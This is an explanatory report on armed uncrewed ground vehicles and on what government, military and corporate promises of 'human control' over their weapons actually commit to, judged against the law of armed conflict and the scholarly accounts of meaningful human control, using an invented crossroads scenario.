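# Meaningful human control and the claim that humans always control the weapons on autonomous ground vehicles

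## Armed vehicles without a crew: the basic ideas

An armed uncrewed ground vehicle is a land vehicle that carries a weapon and has nobody aboard. A person may drive it remotely, its own software may drive it, or the two may share the driving. Armies want these vehicles because they can fire from places where a soldier would probably die. Governments that field them tend to assure the public that a human still controls the weapon. To judge that claim, readers need to know something about the vehicles, the stages of an attack and the law that governs attacks.

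### The vehicles and what they carry

UNIDIR's *Uncrewed Ground Systems* (2023), a primer from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, divides a typical uncrewed ground system into a vehicle, a payload and a control system. The vehicle has a frame, a power source, sensors and a radio. The payload may be food, medical supplies or a gun. The control system consists of the operator, an interface such as a tablet, and the link between the operator and the vehicle. Wheeled vehicles use the least power. Tracked vehicles do better off-road but are slow and noisy, and legged vehicles can carry only small weapons.

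The idea dates back at least to the First World War, when the French army deployed a remote-controlled vehicle, the Schneider Crocodile (Noone, 2026, *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine’s front line*). Manufacturers have exhibited models with machine guns and rockets since about 2000, but buyers showed little enthusiasm (Shephard, *Armed UGVs make an impact and become a mature reality*). In 2023, UNIDIR still described the main military use of uncrewed ground vehicles as finding and disposing of mines and improvised bombs.

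Ground vehicles became prominent in the war in Ukraine by carrying supplies to isolated positions and bringing back the wounded. According to Noone, their use to hold and retake ground sped up only from about the spring of 2026, helped by Starlink satellite terminals that give Ukrainian operators a steadier link than ordinary radio. In one attack north of Dobropillya, in the Donetsk region, operators killed a five-man Russian squad using three aerial drones and two ground vehicles with heavy machine guns, with no Ukrainian infantry present. *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (Axe, 2026) reported a later, larger assault by 28 armed vehicles. Russian drones defeated it, but Ukraine is building ground vehicles by the tens of thousands.

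One of the models used in that war is the Droid TW 12.7. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, in *The Ministry of Defence has codified the Droid TW 12.7*, describes it as a tracked platform with a 12.7 mm Browning machine gun, which a soldier operates remotely with a tablet. According to Washington Technology's *A Ukrainian ground robot defended a position from Russian assault* (2026), a spokesperson for Ukraine's 3rd Army Corps said that a single Droid held a "key intersection" for 45 days in the summer of 2025 while its operator sat about 10 kilometres away. During that time, its crew pulled it back every two days for several hours to service it, reload it and recharge the battery.

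That detail comes from *Ukraine’s ground robot fleet expands with the addition of the Zmiy Droid*, in which Ukraine’s Ministry of Defence introduces the Zmiy Droid 12.7, a newer vehicle with an armoured hull and a gun of the same calibre. One operator controls both the vehicle and the gun. The weapon station also has AI software that can acquire and track targets automatically, so the machine already does some of the aiming for the operator.

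The US Marine Corps' ROGUE-Fires is a much larger vehicle, an armoured truck without a cabin that carries two Naval Strike Missiles for use against ships. IoT World Today's *Marines Add Self-Driving Missile Launchers* describes the launcher as remotely operated and reports an order to put self-driving software, called AutoDrive, on 48 of the vehicles. According to the trade publication Breaking Defense, the Marines will also keep the older ways of moving the trucks, in which a person drives from a distance or the truck follows a leader. The U.S. Army's *Marines adopt Army autonomous software for ROGUE Fires* explains that in the leader-follower arrangement, a crewed vehicle goes in front and a string of uncrewed ones copies its route.

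### Driving and shooting

The word "autonomous" covers two abilities in these vehicles. One is driving without a human driver. The other is selecting and engaging targets, which means choosing a particular target and applying force to it. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a survey from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), treats mobility and targeting under separate headings. The distinction is useful because a machine can have either ability without the other.

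An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by a person. The US Department of Defense uses nearly these words in its Directive 3000.09, which Sari (2026) quotes, and states agreed on a definition of lethal autonomous weapon systems in Geneva in September 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, describes how such weapons work in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). A person activates the weapon, its sensors measure things such as heat, shape, speed or sound, and it strikes when they match a stored "target profile". The profile is general, such as the radar signature of a type of military vehicle, and anything that fits it will trigger the weapon. The user therefore does not choose the specific target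 and probably will not know which object or person will be hit, or exactly when and where. A landmine works this way without AI.

According to the ICRC, a system is not an autonomous weapon merely because software steers it or locks on to a target that a person has already defined. For example, a ROGUE-Fires truck that drives itself to a beach and waits for a person to launch its missiles is autonomous only in its driving.

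The reverse case, in which a person drives and the weapon selects and engages targets by itself, is older and more common. Some crewed tanks carry an active protection system, which detects an incoming rocket and shoots it down faster than anyone inside could react. The Phalanx gun, which defends ships against missiles and has been in service since 1980, searches for, detects and evaluates threats by itself while sailors steer the ship. Many autonomous weapons do not move at all. An army could also fit a remotely driven vehicle with a gun that fires by itself.

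At present, driving is the harder skill on broken ground. Mud, dust and rain interfere with sensors, and Noone reports that even machines with the latest vision software struggle to cross the churned-up land between the Ukrainian and Russian lines. Remote driving is also hard. A Ukrainian official told Washington Technology that it was a misconception to think any aerial drone pilot could sit down and operate a ground vehicle, because there are so many more obstacles. But these driving problems do not prevent software from firing the weapon, and a vehicle ordered to stay in one place needs very little driving.

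The two abilities do affect each other in one respect. The gun goes wherever the vehicle goes, so software that picks the route also helps decide who comes within range. This matters a good deal for a weapon that fires by itself, because the ICRC expects the person who activates it to have considered every strike it might make anywhere in the area where it is active.

### The steps of an attack

Military manuals divide an attack in various ways, but six steps are enough here. A person or a machine has to *find* an object (notice that it is there), *identify* it as a tank, a tractor or a man with a rifle, *track* its position as it moves, *select* it as the thing to attack, and *engage* it by applying force. The last step, which people tend to forget, is to *assess* what the fire did and whether there is reason to fire again.

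Different people and machines can take different steps. In the defence of the intersection, according to the corps spokesperson, drones overhead detected enemy movement and relayed the information in real time. Once a threat was confirmed, the operator received a signal and fired the machine gun. The published account does not name who confirmed the threat, so the operator may have relied on somebody else's identification, though a human plainly controlled the gun. With the Zmiy Droid, software can do the tracking. An autonomous weapon is defined by how the selecting and engaging steps are carried out, but a mistake in identifying the target will carry through to both steps, whether a person or a machine takes them.

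Soldiers, officials and campaigners often compress all this into a phrase about "the loop", meaning the cycle from sensing to firing. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), an early call for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, set out the usual three terms:

- A human is **in the loop** if the weapon can select targets and apply force only on a human command.
- A human is **on the loop** if the weapon selects and engages by itself while an operator oversees it and can override it.
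- A human is **out of the loop** if the weapon selects and engages without any human input or interaction.

These phrases are useful but loose. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, grants their appeal but says "in the loop" conveys only "a degree of direct human involvement", which is much weaker than a command for each shot. Even if the term requires such a command, it covers both an operator who finds a target on the video feed and aims at it and one who taps "approve" when software proposes a target. Such arrangements differ in how much the person decides. The line between "on the loop" and "out of the loop" is no clearer. Human Rights Watch counted a weapon as fully autonomous if its human supervision was too limited to matter, and quoted Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lawyer who favoured such weapons, as saying that oversight fails when the operator is "merely a rubber stamp". The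 phrases are also ambiguous for a vehicle, since a person can be out of the loop for the driving but in it for the gun.

### The law that applies

International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, governs attacks made with any weapon. Three of its rules matter most for a gun on an uncrewed vehicle.

*Distinction* requires the parties to a conflict to tell civilians from combatants, and civilian objects from military objectives, at all times, and to attack only combatants and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. Soldiers gain protection when they surrender or when wounds or sickness leave them unable to fight, and the ICRC points out that this can happen within seconds. The change can also be hard to detect because, to a sensor, a soldier laying down a weapon may look much like one about to shoulder it.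 Even a white flag is ambiguous, because some states, including France and Belgium, read it as surrender, while the United States and Canada read it as a wish to talk. Objects can change status too. A civilian truck is a lawful target while it carries troops to the front and generally stops being one when that use ends.

An attack on a lawful target can be legal even if it harms civilians, but the rule of *proportionality* forbids it if the foreseeable harm to civilians and civilian objects would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. The attacker has to make this comparison before the attack, with the information available then, and there is no formula for it.

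*Precautions in attack* are the practical duties that implement the other two rules. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means and methods that minimize civilian harm, and cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is unlawful or that the harm would be excessive. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, codifies these duties.

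Lawyers disagree about whether the rules require a human to make each of these judgements. The ICRC argues that the rules presuppose human judgement in the particular context, and that nobody can hand this judgement over to a machine. *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* examines the same rules, including Article 57, and concludes that there is currently no requirement for human judgement in selecting and attacking targets. The disagreement helps explain why many governments want a new agreement and others think the existing law is enough.

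The main forum for that argument has been the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that bans or restricts weapons which cause unnecessary suffering to soldiers or strike civilians indiscriminately. It has 128 parties, including Russia, Ukraine and the United States, according to *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW*, a list kept by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA). The convention itself contains general provisions, and the prohibitions are in five protocols, on undetectable fragments, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and explosive remnants of war. Any party may propose a further protocol on weapons that the existing ones do not cover. The parties have acted early before. They banned blinding lasers in 1995, before anybody had used them, according to UNODA.

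The treaty's parties decide by consensus, so a single determined government can block a decision. States also join each protocol separately, so a new protocol would bind only those that accepted it. Since 2017 the parties have discussed lethal autonomous weapons in a Group of Governmental Experts, which adopted a consensus report on 4 September 2026, ahead of the treaty's review conference that November.

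### A crossroads at night

The following case is invented, though it borrows from the Ukrainian intersection.

At dusk, a company commander sends an uncrewed vehicle to a country crossroads about a kilometre behind a thinly held front line. Its task is to hold the crossroads until six in the morning and stop enemy soldiers from getting through. The vehicle runs on tracks and carries a heavy machine gun, a day camera and a thermal camera. From where it parks, its cameras can see about 600 metres along three of the roads and less along the fourth, where trees block the view.

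The operator sits in a cellar seven kilometres away with a tablet, a radio link to the vehicle and a telephone line to the commander. For part of the night, a small drone will circle above the junction and send its own pictures. The radio link is usually good, but it has failed twice this week, once for a few seconds and once for eleven minutes.

Enemy soldiers have been coming through this sector on foot in twos and threes, sometimes with their equipment on a handcart. A village lies 900 metres to the east. Most of its people have left, but about forty remain, and the road to the nearest working well and the nearest doctor runs through the crossroads. The army has announced a curfew, but not everybody in the village has heard of it, and people with a sick child or an empty water tank may go out anyway. The commander's own soldiers may also come back this way before dawn if they can no longer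 hold their position.

A person 500 metres away appears on the thermal camera as a small, pale, upright shape. The crew will bring the vehicle back at six o'clock to recharge it.

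## What armies and ministries promise

Suppose the army that sent the vehicle to the crossroads announces that a human always controls the gun. People in the village might think this means a soldier looks at everyone on the road before the gun fires. The army might mean only that an officer picked the place, set the hours and will answer for the result. Both could be honest interpretations of the announcement. A government's commitment under such an assurance depends on who has to decide, what that person decides, and how easily somebody can change the rule.

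### Britain: from "control" to "involvement"

In *MoD AI projects list shows UK is developing technology*, the campaign group Drone Wars UK quotes the British government's standing line that the UK "does not possess fully autonomous weapons and has no intention of developing them". The Ministry of Defence used this line in its 2017 doctrine on unmanned aircraft, where it also promised that British weapons would always operate under human control.

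The same doctrine, however, defined autonomy very narrowly. A system counted as autonomous only if it could understand "higher-level intent and direction", which roughly means grasping what its commander wants and working out its own way of achieving it. A gun that fires at any warm, upright shape doesn't meet that definition, so an army could leave it to select and engage targets on its own and still truthfully deny owning a fully autonomous weapon. The promise of human control would still apply, but the dispute would then be about what counts as control.

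Parliament's research office for science and technology, POST, lists the Phalanx gun among the automatic air defences that the UK operates, and cites an estimate that 89 countries use systems of this general kind. In its automatic mode, a Phalanx fits the American definition of an autonomous weapon system but not the British definition of 2017. The two governments could therefore both describe the gun accurately and give their citizens opposite impressions of whether it is autonomous.

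A statement of "no intention" is not a ban either. The Register (2018) reported on researchers who were worried about Taranis, an experimental drone that the ministry developed with the arms company BAE Systems. The drone could search an area for targets, and the researchers pointed out that the rules allowing only humans to authorise firing "could change".

The wording changed in 2022, when the ministry published a policy on AI in defence. The policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This is an improvement in that it covers weapons according to what they do. A government cannot escape it by defining "autonomous" narrowly, and a Phalanx plainly falls under it. But it is also weaker, because "involvement" is less than control and somebody has to judge what is appropriate in each context. The policy mentions two forms of involvement,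 supervising the weapon in real time and exercising control by setting the limits within which it operates. Setting the limits beforehand is pre-authorised engagement, in which nobody approves the individual target.

Drone Wars UK's *Killing By Code* calls this policy "vague to the point of meaninglessness" and says nobody can know how it will work in practice. That goes a little too far, because the policy does exclude a weapon that people switch on and forget. But hardly any army wants such a weapon, and the wording gives little help with the cases that armies do argue about. The briefing also describes contracts with 26 companies for software to support targeting decisions in the British Army. The tender concerned the "Decide" element of the target acquisition cycle, where the public would expect to find a human. Chris Cole, the group's director, told Computer Weekly that speeding up these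 decisions "significantly erodes human oversight and accountability". Supporters answer that the software is meant to speed them up, because a slow decision can let the target escape.

Plans to spend more on military technology have intensified the dispute. According to Drone Wars UK's *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes* (2026), the government's investment plan sets aside £5 billion for drones, over £5 billion for military AI and £1.8 billion for a "Digital Targeting Web". Overton (2026), in *Autonomous military targeting*, connects these plans with worries about human control and with the ministry's failure to record the civilians it harms. Without such records, the ministry has no good way to find out whether the human involvement it promises prevents civilian casualties. Cole and Wilkinson (2026), in *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, are more sympathetic to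 the programme's aims. They accept that Britain wants an edge in military AI and ask for mandatory testing and more openness about how the armed forces use it.

The government has answered in general terms. UK Parliament's *Armed Conflict* (2026) records a question from the Conservative MP Stuart Anderson about how Britain works with its partners to regulate military AI. Uma Kumaran replied for the Foreign Office on 20 October that the UK promotes "safe, legal and ethical" development and use, and listed its work at the United Nations and in NATO. She did not mention human control. Anderson had asked about international cooperation, so the omission does not show that the policy has changed, but her reply does not address the critics' concerns.

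### The American directive

The main American policy is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012. The version on the Pentagon's directives website, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires the armed services to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

This is a rule about design, not a promise that a human will decide on every shot, though people often read it that way. A weapon can allow for judgement that a tired operator never exercises. The rule covers commanders as well as operators, so the relevant judgement may be one that an officer made hours earlier. It also doesn't specify how much judgement is required. Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) explains that in the American view the right level varies with the weapon,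 the mission and even the function within a single weapon. A system that shoots down drones under heavy attack may need less human input in the moment than a munition that circles over a city looking for a target.

There is a sensible case for this flexibility, because a rule requiring a human decision for each shot would disable defences against missiles, which arrive too fast for a person to respond. The same article warns, however, that without stronger safeguards the standard may become "more formal than substantive" in a future war.

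The directive also contains more definite requirements. The services must test their weapons realistically, against opponents who adapt. A weapon must complete its engagements within the time and area that the commander and operator intended, or else break off or prompt the operator for further input. The controls must show trained operators which actions they perform and which the system performs, and give them clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Because an inspector could check compliance with these rules, they would do more for the villagers than the famous phrase does.

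Certain weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before the services field them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. For the vehicle at the crossroads, the rules work out roughly like this:

- **A person aims and fires, or approves each target that software proposes.** The gun needs no senior review, provided it has no mode in which it is meant to select and engage by itself.
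- **The gun fires by itself at drones that attack the vehicle, while a person supervises.** It again needs no senior review. The directive exempts the supervised defence of deployed uncrewed vehicles against "materiel targets", meaning objects rather than people.
- **The gun selects and engages people by itself.** It needs approval both times, and the officials may give it.
- **New software turns a remotely controlled gun into one that selects and engages people by itself.** The directive treats this as a new autonomous weapon, so it needs the same two approvals.

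The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. So the directive slows the adoption of autonomous weapons and makes particular officials answer for them, but it does not ban them. When the 2023 version appeared, Breaking Defense reported the Pentagon's explanation that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

The directive says that AI in weapons must conform to the Pentagon's ethical principles and its strategy for responsible AI. But Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, described an October report by a congressional watchdog in which officials said that AI projects, including weapons, do not always closely follow the department's guidelines. This suggests that readers should be careful about treating a Pentagon policy as a description of Pentagon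 practice, though it does not prove that any weapon has broken the rule on human judgment.

### What the Army said about ATLAS

A 2019 dispute shows how an assurance can grow as people repeat it. The US Army was looking for companies to work on ATLAS, the Advanced Targeting and Lethality Automated System, an aiming aid for gunners in ground combat vehicles. In its notice, the Army asked for technology that would let vehicles find and engage targets at least three times as fast as gunners do by hand. The word "engage" caused alarm because it covers firing as well as aiming.

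Army Technology described the response as clarifying that humans would always have the final decision on lethal action. It also said that Directive 3000.09 requires a human to decide on every use of lethal force, so that operators can veto what the machine proposes. The directive's actual rule is much weaker. The Army worded its revised notice more carefully, stating that the directive still governed the project and that nothing in the notice changed the department's policy.

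"Veto" is ambiguous. It can mean refusing a target under per-target approval, where the software proposes a target and no shot follows unless a person acts. It can also mean stopping a shot under supervised operation, where the software proposes a target and fires after a few seconds unless the operator intervenes, so the gun also fires when the operator is distracted or unsure. Noel Sharkey, a professor of AI and robotics who was speaking for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, told the magazine that the word "raises alarm bells". He would not call it meaningful human control if the weapon chose the target and the person could only veto the choice.

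ATLAS was an aid for a gunner sitting in the vehicle, and the Army's notice did not ask for a gun that fires without a gunner. But an army that wanted such a gun could probably reuse much of the same software in a vehicle with nobody aboard.

### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which requires the department to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline was 3 September. In July Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending, and the directives website has the January 2023 text.

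The president's memorandum requires the new directive to ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". AI must also be controllable, which the memorandum defines as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and to take corrective action. Commanders remain accountable. But the memorandum does not require the department to keep the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". A weapon operating under supervision could meet the memorandum's definition of controllable, perhaps even if the correction came only after the first shot.

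Critics have raised different objections to the order. In a letter to the Pentagon, Senator Ruben Gallego argues that 90 days may be too short to study the risks to American troops, and asks how the new version will prevent friendly fire (Gallego 2026). CSIS, a Washington think tank that favours faster adoption, welcomes the revision in *Defining Autonomy* but wants a broader definition. People still apply the directive mainly to the drone or missile that does the damage. CSIS argues that software that coordinates many weapons at once increasingly chooses the targets, and that the rules should cover this software too. This also applies to ground vehicles, where an operator may personally fire the gun at a target that a distant computer chose.

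A Senate committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill would oblige the department to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The phrase comes from the directive, but the directive asks for weapons that *allow* people to exercise judgement, while the draft would require people to exercise it. If the draft became law, the Pentagon could no longer drop the requirement on its own authority, though "appropriate" would still be undefined.

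The new rules are not yet known, but they will apply to far more machines. The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its scattered drone programmes together. The command is due to begin operating by October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

### The Marines, and opponents who promise nothing

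The Marine Corps' strategy for its ground forces, Ground Combat Element 2040, puts "human-centered warfighting" first among its five pillars and says that technology "enhances human judgment but never replaces it", according to the Washington Examiner's *Marines confronted with catch-22 over new AI with human control strategy*. "Never" is stronger than any wording in Directive 3000.09. But the sentence describes the character of a force and doesn't specify whose judgement it means or about what, so the judgement could be a marine's decision about where to put an automatic gun.

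The newspaper, not the Corps, adds that adversaries may not do the same, which could put the United States at a disadvantage. The White House takes a similar view in NSPM-11, which says that competitors use AI and autonomous technology "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". There is some evidence for this. CSIS says that no country has yet fielded a weapon that is autonomous from start to finish, but that Russia has come closest with its V2U drone. Cole and Wilkinson cite a report that a fully autonomous Russian drone killed three Ukrainian civilians in July 2026, apparently the first documented case of its kind in that war.

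The worry is strongest where only a machine can react in time, as with an incoming missile, and Directive 3000.09 already allows for much of that. The worry is weaker at the crossroads, where the enemy arrives on foot and an operator will usually have at least several seconds to look. Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch also disputes that restraint is pointless unless everybody joins in. In Common Dreams' *As Hegseth Touts Autonomous Warfare Command, Human Rights Expert Pushes Civilian Protections*, Coyle points to the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions and argues that major powers that reject such rules eventually follow them. That record is encouraging, but it took decades to build, and neither weapon gave its users the speed advantage that armies now hope to get from autonomy.

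Ukraine officially describes the Droid TW 12.7 as a remotely operated vehicle. That description is plainer and more informative than most assurances, but it covers only one machine and does not commit Ukraine to making the next model remotely operated too.

### Companies and their contracts

Manufacturers' assurances are limited because the buyer decides how to use the product. Palantir, whose software helps armed forces find targets, has repeatedly said that its software does not make lethal decisions and that humans remain responsible for selecting and approving targets, according to Drone Wars UK's *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing*. Taken literally, this means that humans approve every target, which is more than either the British or the American government promises. But Palantir does not employ the people who approve the targets, and cannot make them take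 their time over each decision.

A company can try to limit how a buyer uses its product through the contract. In a dispute with the Pentagon in February 2026, Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, insisted on restrictions that would keep its models out of fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The Pentagon refused and demanded access for "any lawful use", as the Lieber Institute recounts. Anthropic would not give way, lost a $200 million contract and faced a government blacklist, which led to legal battles. OpenAI then reached an agreement that refers to the Pentagon's existing policy requirements for human control.

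The Pentagon's position has some merit. Elected governments and their commanders answer for how they fight, and it would be strange if a supplier could withdraw a weapon's software during a war because it disliked the mission. NSPM-11 later made this a general rule by requiring agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system on which the armed forces depend. But "any lawful use" includes fully autonomous weapons wherever the law allows them, and Directive 3000.09 does not forbid them. A contract that relies on existing policy may also give less protection than it seems to, depending on what happens when the policy changes. The president ordered the department to change that policy four months after the dispute.

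### The promises side by side

The table compares what the assurances literally commit their authors to. "Policy" means the organisation can hold its own staff to the rule, but an outsider probably could not enforce it.

| Assurance | Who decides | What the person decides | Future systems | Does it bind? | Who can waive or change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK doctrine, 2017 | A human, not specified | How weapons operate, in general | States an intention only | Policy | The ministry |
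| UK policy since 2022 | A supervisor, or whoever sets the limits | Each target or the whole mission, depending on context | Yes | Policy | The ministry |
| US Directive 3000.09 | Commanders and operators | The use of force, at an "appropriate" level | Yes, including modified weapons | Policy | The deputy secretary can waive the senior review; the department can rewrite the directive |
| ATLAS clarification, as Army Technology reported it | The operator | Each use of lethal force | Unclear | A statement about policy | The department |
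| US Senate committee draft, 2026 | Personnel, including commanders and operators | The use of force, at an "appropriate" level | Yes | Yes, if it becomes law | Congress |
| Marine Corps ground strategy | Marines, not specified | Not specified | Yes, up to 2040 | A statement of aims | The Corps |
| Palantir | The customer's staff | Each target | Describes its present software | A company statement | The company |

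Assurances that a human will decide on each target have the weakest support. They come from a news report about one project and a company's description of its product. The rules that bind an entire department don't specify the level at which humans decide.

### True and false at the crossroads

The difference matters in practice. Suppose the commander has ordered pre-authorised engagement. At dusk, the commander marked out an area around the junction and told the system to fire at people who approach from the enemy's side, with the order to last until six in the morning. The operator can watch the video and press a stop button. At ten past two, a figure comes up the road pushing a handcart, the software matches it to the stored profile, and the gun fires. The operator is looking at the drone's pictures and does not see the figure until afterwards.

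An army spokesperson could say that a human was in control throughout. That is true if control means that a person chose the mission and its limits. If it means that a person could have stopped the gun, the statement is true only formally, because the operator had that power but no real chance to use it. If it means that a person decided to shoot this particular figure, the statement is false, because nobody made that decision or asked whether the handcart held ammunition or a sick child.

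The official wordings differ in the same way. A British minister could argue that the commander's limits were "context-appropriate human involvement". An American official could argue that the weapon was designed to allow appropriate judgement and that the commander exercised it at dusk, provided the system had passed its senior review. Either argument might fail on the facts, for instance if the commander knew villagers used the road at night, but the official wording permits it. The reported ATLAS promise, that a human always has the final decision on lethal action, would be very hard to defend.

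## What makes human control meaningful

Whether a human controlled the gun at ten past two depends on what "control" requires, and most official promises don't define it. In 2013 the British campaign group Article 36 found this gap in a promise by its own government and asked for "meaningful human control" instead. People have since proposed several accounts of what "meaningful" should mean.

### A reply to a British promise

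On 26 March 2013 Lord Astor of Hever, a defence minister, told the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013), published the following month, compared this pledge with the Ministry of Defence's 2011 doctrine on unmanned systems. The doctrine described an aircraft that looks for a type of target and reports to a supervisor, who may authorise an attack. The ministry thought it would be "only a small technical step" to let the aircraft fire based on its own sensors. It considered this "entirely legal" if the controlling system properly assessed the rules of war.

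The pledge and the doctrine are consistent only if "human control" means very little. Article 36 observed that nobody envisages a weapon for which no human has set any parameters, so if setting parameters counts as control, the pledge excludes nothing. The group called such control "clearly not sufficient". Two months later, in the Commons debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Lethal Autonomous Robotics* (2013), a minister repeated the pledge and said that "there is always a person involved in setting the parameters" when a defensive weapon runs automatically. The government was offering as reassurance the kind of control that Article 36 had called insufficient, though the minister was talking only about defensive systems.

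The word "meaningful" was also meant to exclude a person who fires without thinking. In a briefing for MPs, Article 36 (2015) wrote that control must be more than "a person pressing a button when instructed by a computer". Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, borrow an example from the scholar Peter Asaro. A person sits in a room and fires a weapon by pressing a button whenever a light bulb comes on, knowing nothing about the target or the consequences.

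Both kinds of case could occur at the crossroads. In the first, the gun fires at the figure with the handcart under an order the commander gave at dusk, while the operator is looking at something else. In the second, the army requires the operator to approve each target. The software draws a box around the same figure, and the operator taps "approve" within a second, as with every other box that night.

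Article 36 (2016) mentions "appropriate", "effective", "sufficient" and "necessary" as alternatives to "meaningful", and accepts that any of them would be just as vague until defined. The group prefers "meaningful" partly because it is general, while "appropriate" makes the answer depend on the context. "Effective" would direct attention to outcomes, and an army might then claim that a gun was under effective control because it hit the right people.

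### What a person has to know and do

Article 36 set three conditions for meaningful human control in its first paper. The operator and planners need adequate *information* about the target area, the mission's aims, the attack's likely effects and why the system proposed a particular target. A person must start the attack by a positive *action*. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be *accountable* for what happens.

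The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group that overlaps with Article 36, went further in May 2014. It wanted the commander or operator to have "full contextual and situational awareness of the target area", enough time to deliberate, and a means of stopping the attack quickly. Horowitz and Scharre, writing for a Washington think tank, replied that armies have fought without such knowledge since at least the invention of the catapult. Even simple weapons such as thrown rocks cannot be stopped once released. They argued that a definition that rules out most weapons in history cannot identify what is new about autonomous ones.

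That is a good objection to requiring "full" awareness. It is less convincing against requiring a way to stop, because the gun at the crossroads stays active all night, while a rock is in the air for only a few seconds.

Horowitz and Scharre began instead with weapons that armies already use without much controversy. A fighter pilot may fire at an aircraft too far away to see, relying entirely on sensors and computers, and the missile then steers itself. Automatic defences against missiles were another of their examples. In all these cases, they concluded, control has three components:

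- The operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
- They have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that their action is lawful.
- Designers and testers have made the weapon controllable, and the operators have proper training.

The commander's order at dusk could meet the first of these conditions, because it was a conscious decision. It less clearly meets the second, because the commander knew that about forty villagers depended on the road but could not know who would be walking along it at ten past two. If the village had been empty and the commander's own soldiers had had another way back, the same order might have met both conditions. The tapped approval fails more clearly, because the operator made no informed decision.

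One weakness of this method is that if present practice sets the standard, the standard is hard to use to criticise that practice. Heather Roff, then a researcher at Oxford, and Richard Moyes of Article 36 treat it as an open question how far existing habits should shape the rule. *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Roff and Moyes, 2016) sets out four elements of control. The technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent. The user should have accurate information about the intended outcome, the technology and the context. Humans must act in a timely way and be able to intervene in time. People must also be accountable to a certain standard.

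Much of what makes control meaningful has to be done long before an attack. Roff and Moyes want designers to build interfaces for "the practical user" rather than an ideal user in a laboratory, and to make sure that a weapon can break down without causing a catastrophe. They also allow for another system to intervene instead of a person. Software that stopped the gun from firing whenever a camera detected a child would therefore count towards control, though a human would still have to start the attack while the information behind the decision was current.

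### When somebody has to decide

These lists overlap in describing a person who understands the situation and acts on that understanding, with a weapon that behaves as expected. The disagreement about timing is harder to resolve, because the commander at dusk may have understood the situation quite well, but it then changed.

Roff and Moyes require human control over each individual attack, at the tactical level, where particular units fight particular opponents. A general who approves a campaign does not control every attack in it. Before a machine moves from one attack to the next, a human must make a legal judgement about the next one and order it. Roff and Moyes worry that autonomy will stretch the meaning of "attack". If an army could count a whole night's shooting as one attack, a single legal judgement at dusk would cover everyone who came along the road that night.

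They concede that nobody has fixed the practical boundaries of an attack. One attack can involve several bursts of fire at several targets, and it is unclear how far apart these may be. If three soldiers reach the crossroads together at ten o'clock and take cover, the fight with them is plausibly one attack, however often the gun fires. A lone figure who appears four hours later is very hard to count as part of that attack, and on that reading the gun started a new one by itself at ten past two.

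Article 36's 2016 paper adds the rule of thumb that, in environments of equal complexity, a larger area and a longer period of operation mean less control, because people come and go and the commander's purpose may change. A large patch of open sea may still be easier to understand than a small patch of land. The rule sets no time limit, but commanders can use it to compare their options. An order covering one road for an hour gives more control than one covering four roads until morning.

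Ekelhof (2019), a scholar of military targeting, takes a different view in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons*. Ekelhof complains that "nobody knows what the concept actually means in practice", and looks for control in the whole military targeting process instead of in the last person to touch the weapon. An example from Horowitz and Scharre shows the appeal of this approach. A pilot bombs a fixed target that lawyers, staff officers and commanders have approved in advance. The pilot neither identified nor selected the target, and relies on sensors to find it. If the pilot had to exercise all the control, this ordinary air strike would not be under meaningful human control. It is more natural to conclude that several people each controlled part of the strike.

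Scholars already disagreed about what makes human control meaningful before Ekelhof wrote. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) contrasts Roorda, who thinks NATO's targeting procedures can preserve meaningful control, with O'Connell and Asaro, who insist that a human must make a "near-time decision" to start each attack.

Investigators following Ekelhof's approach would start with events well before dusk. They would ask who chose the crossroads, what the staff knew about the well and the doctor, who wrote the target profile, and why part of the village never heard about the curfew. They would probably find plenty of human control and several human mistakes. This approach would also be fairer to the operator, who inherited a bad plan.

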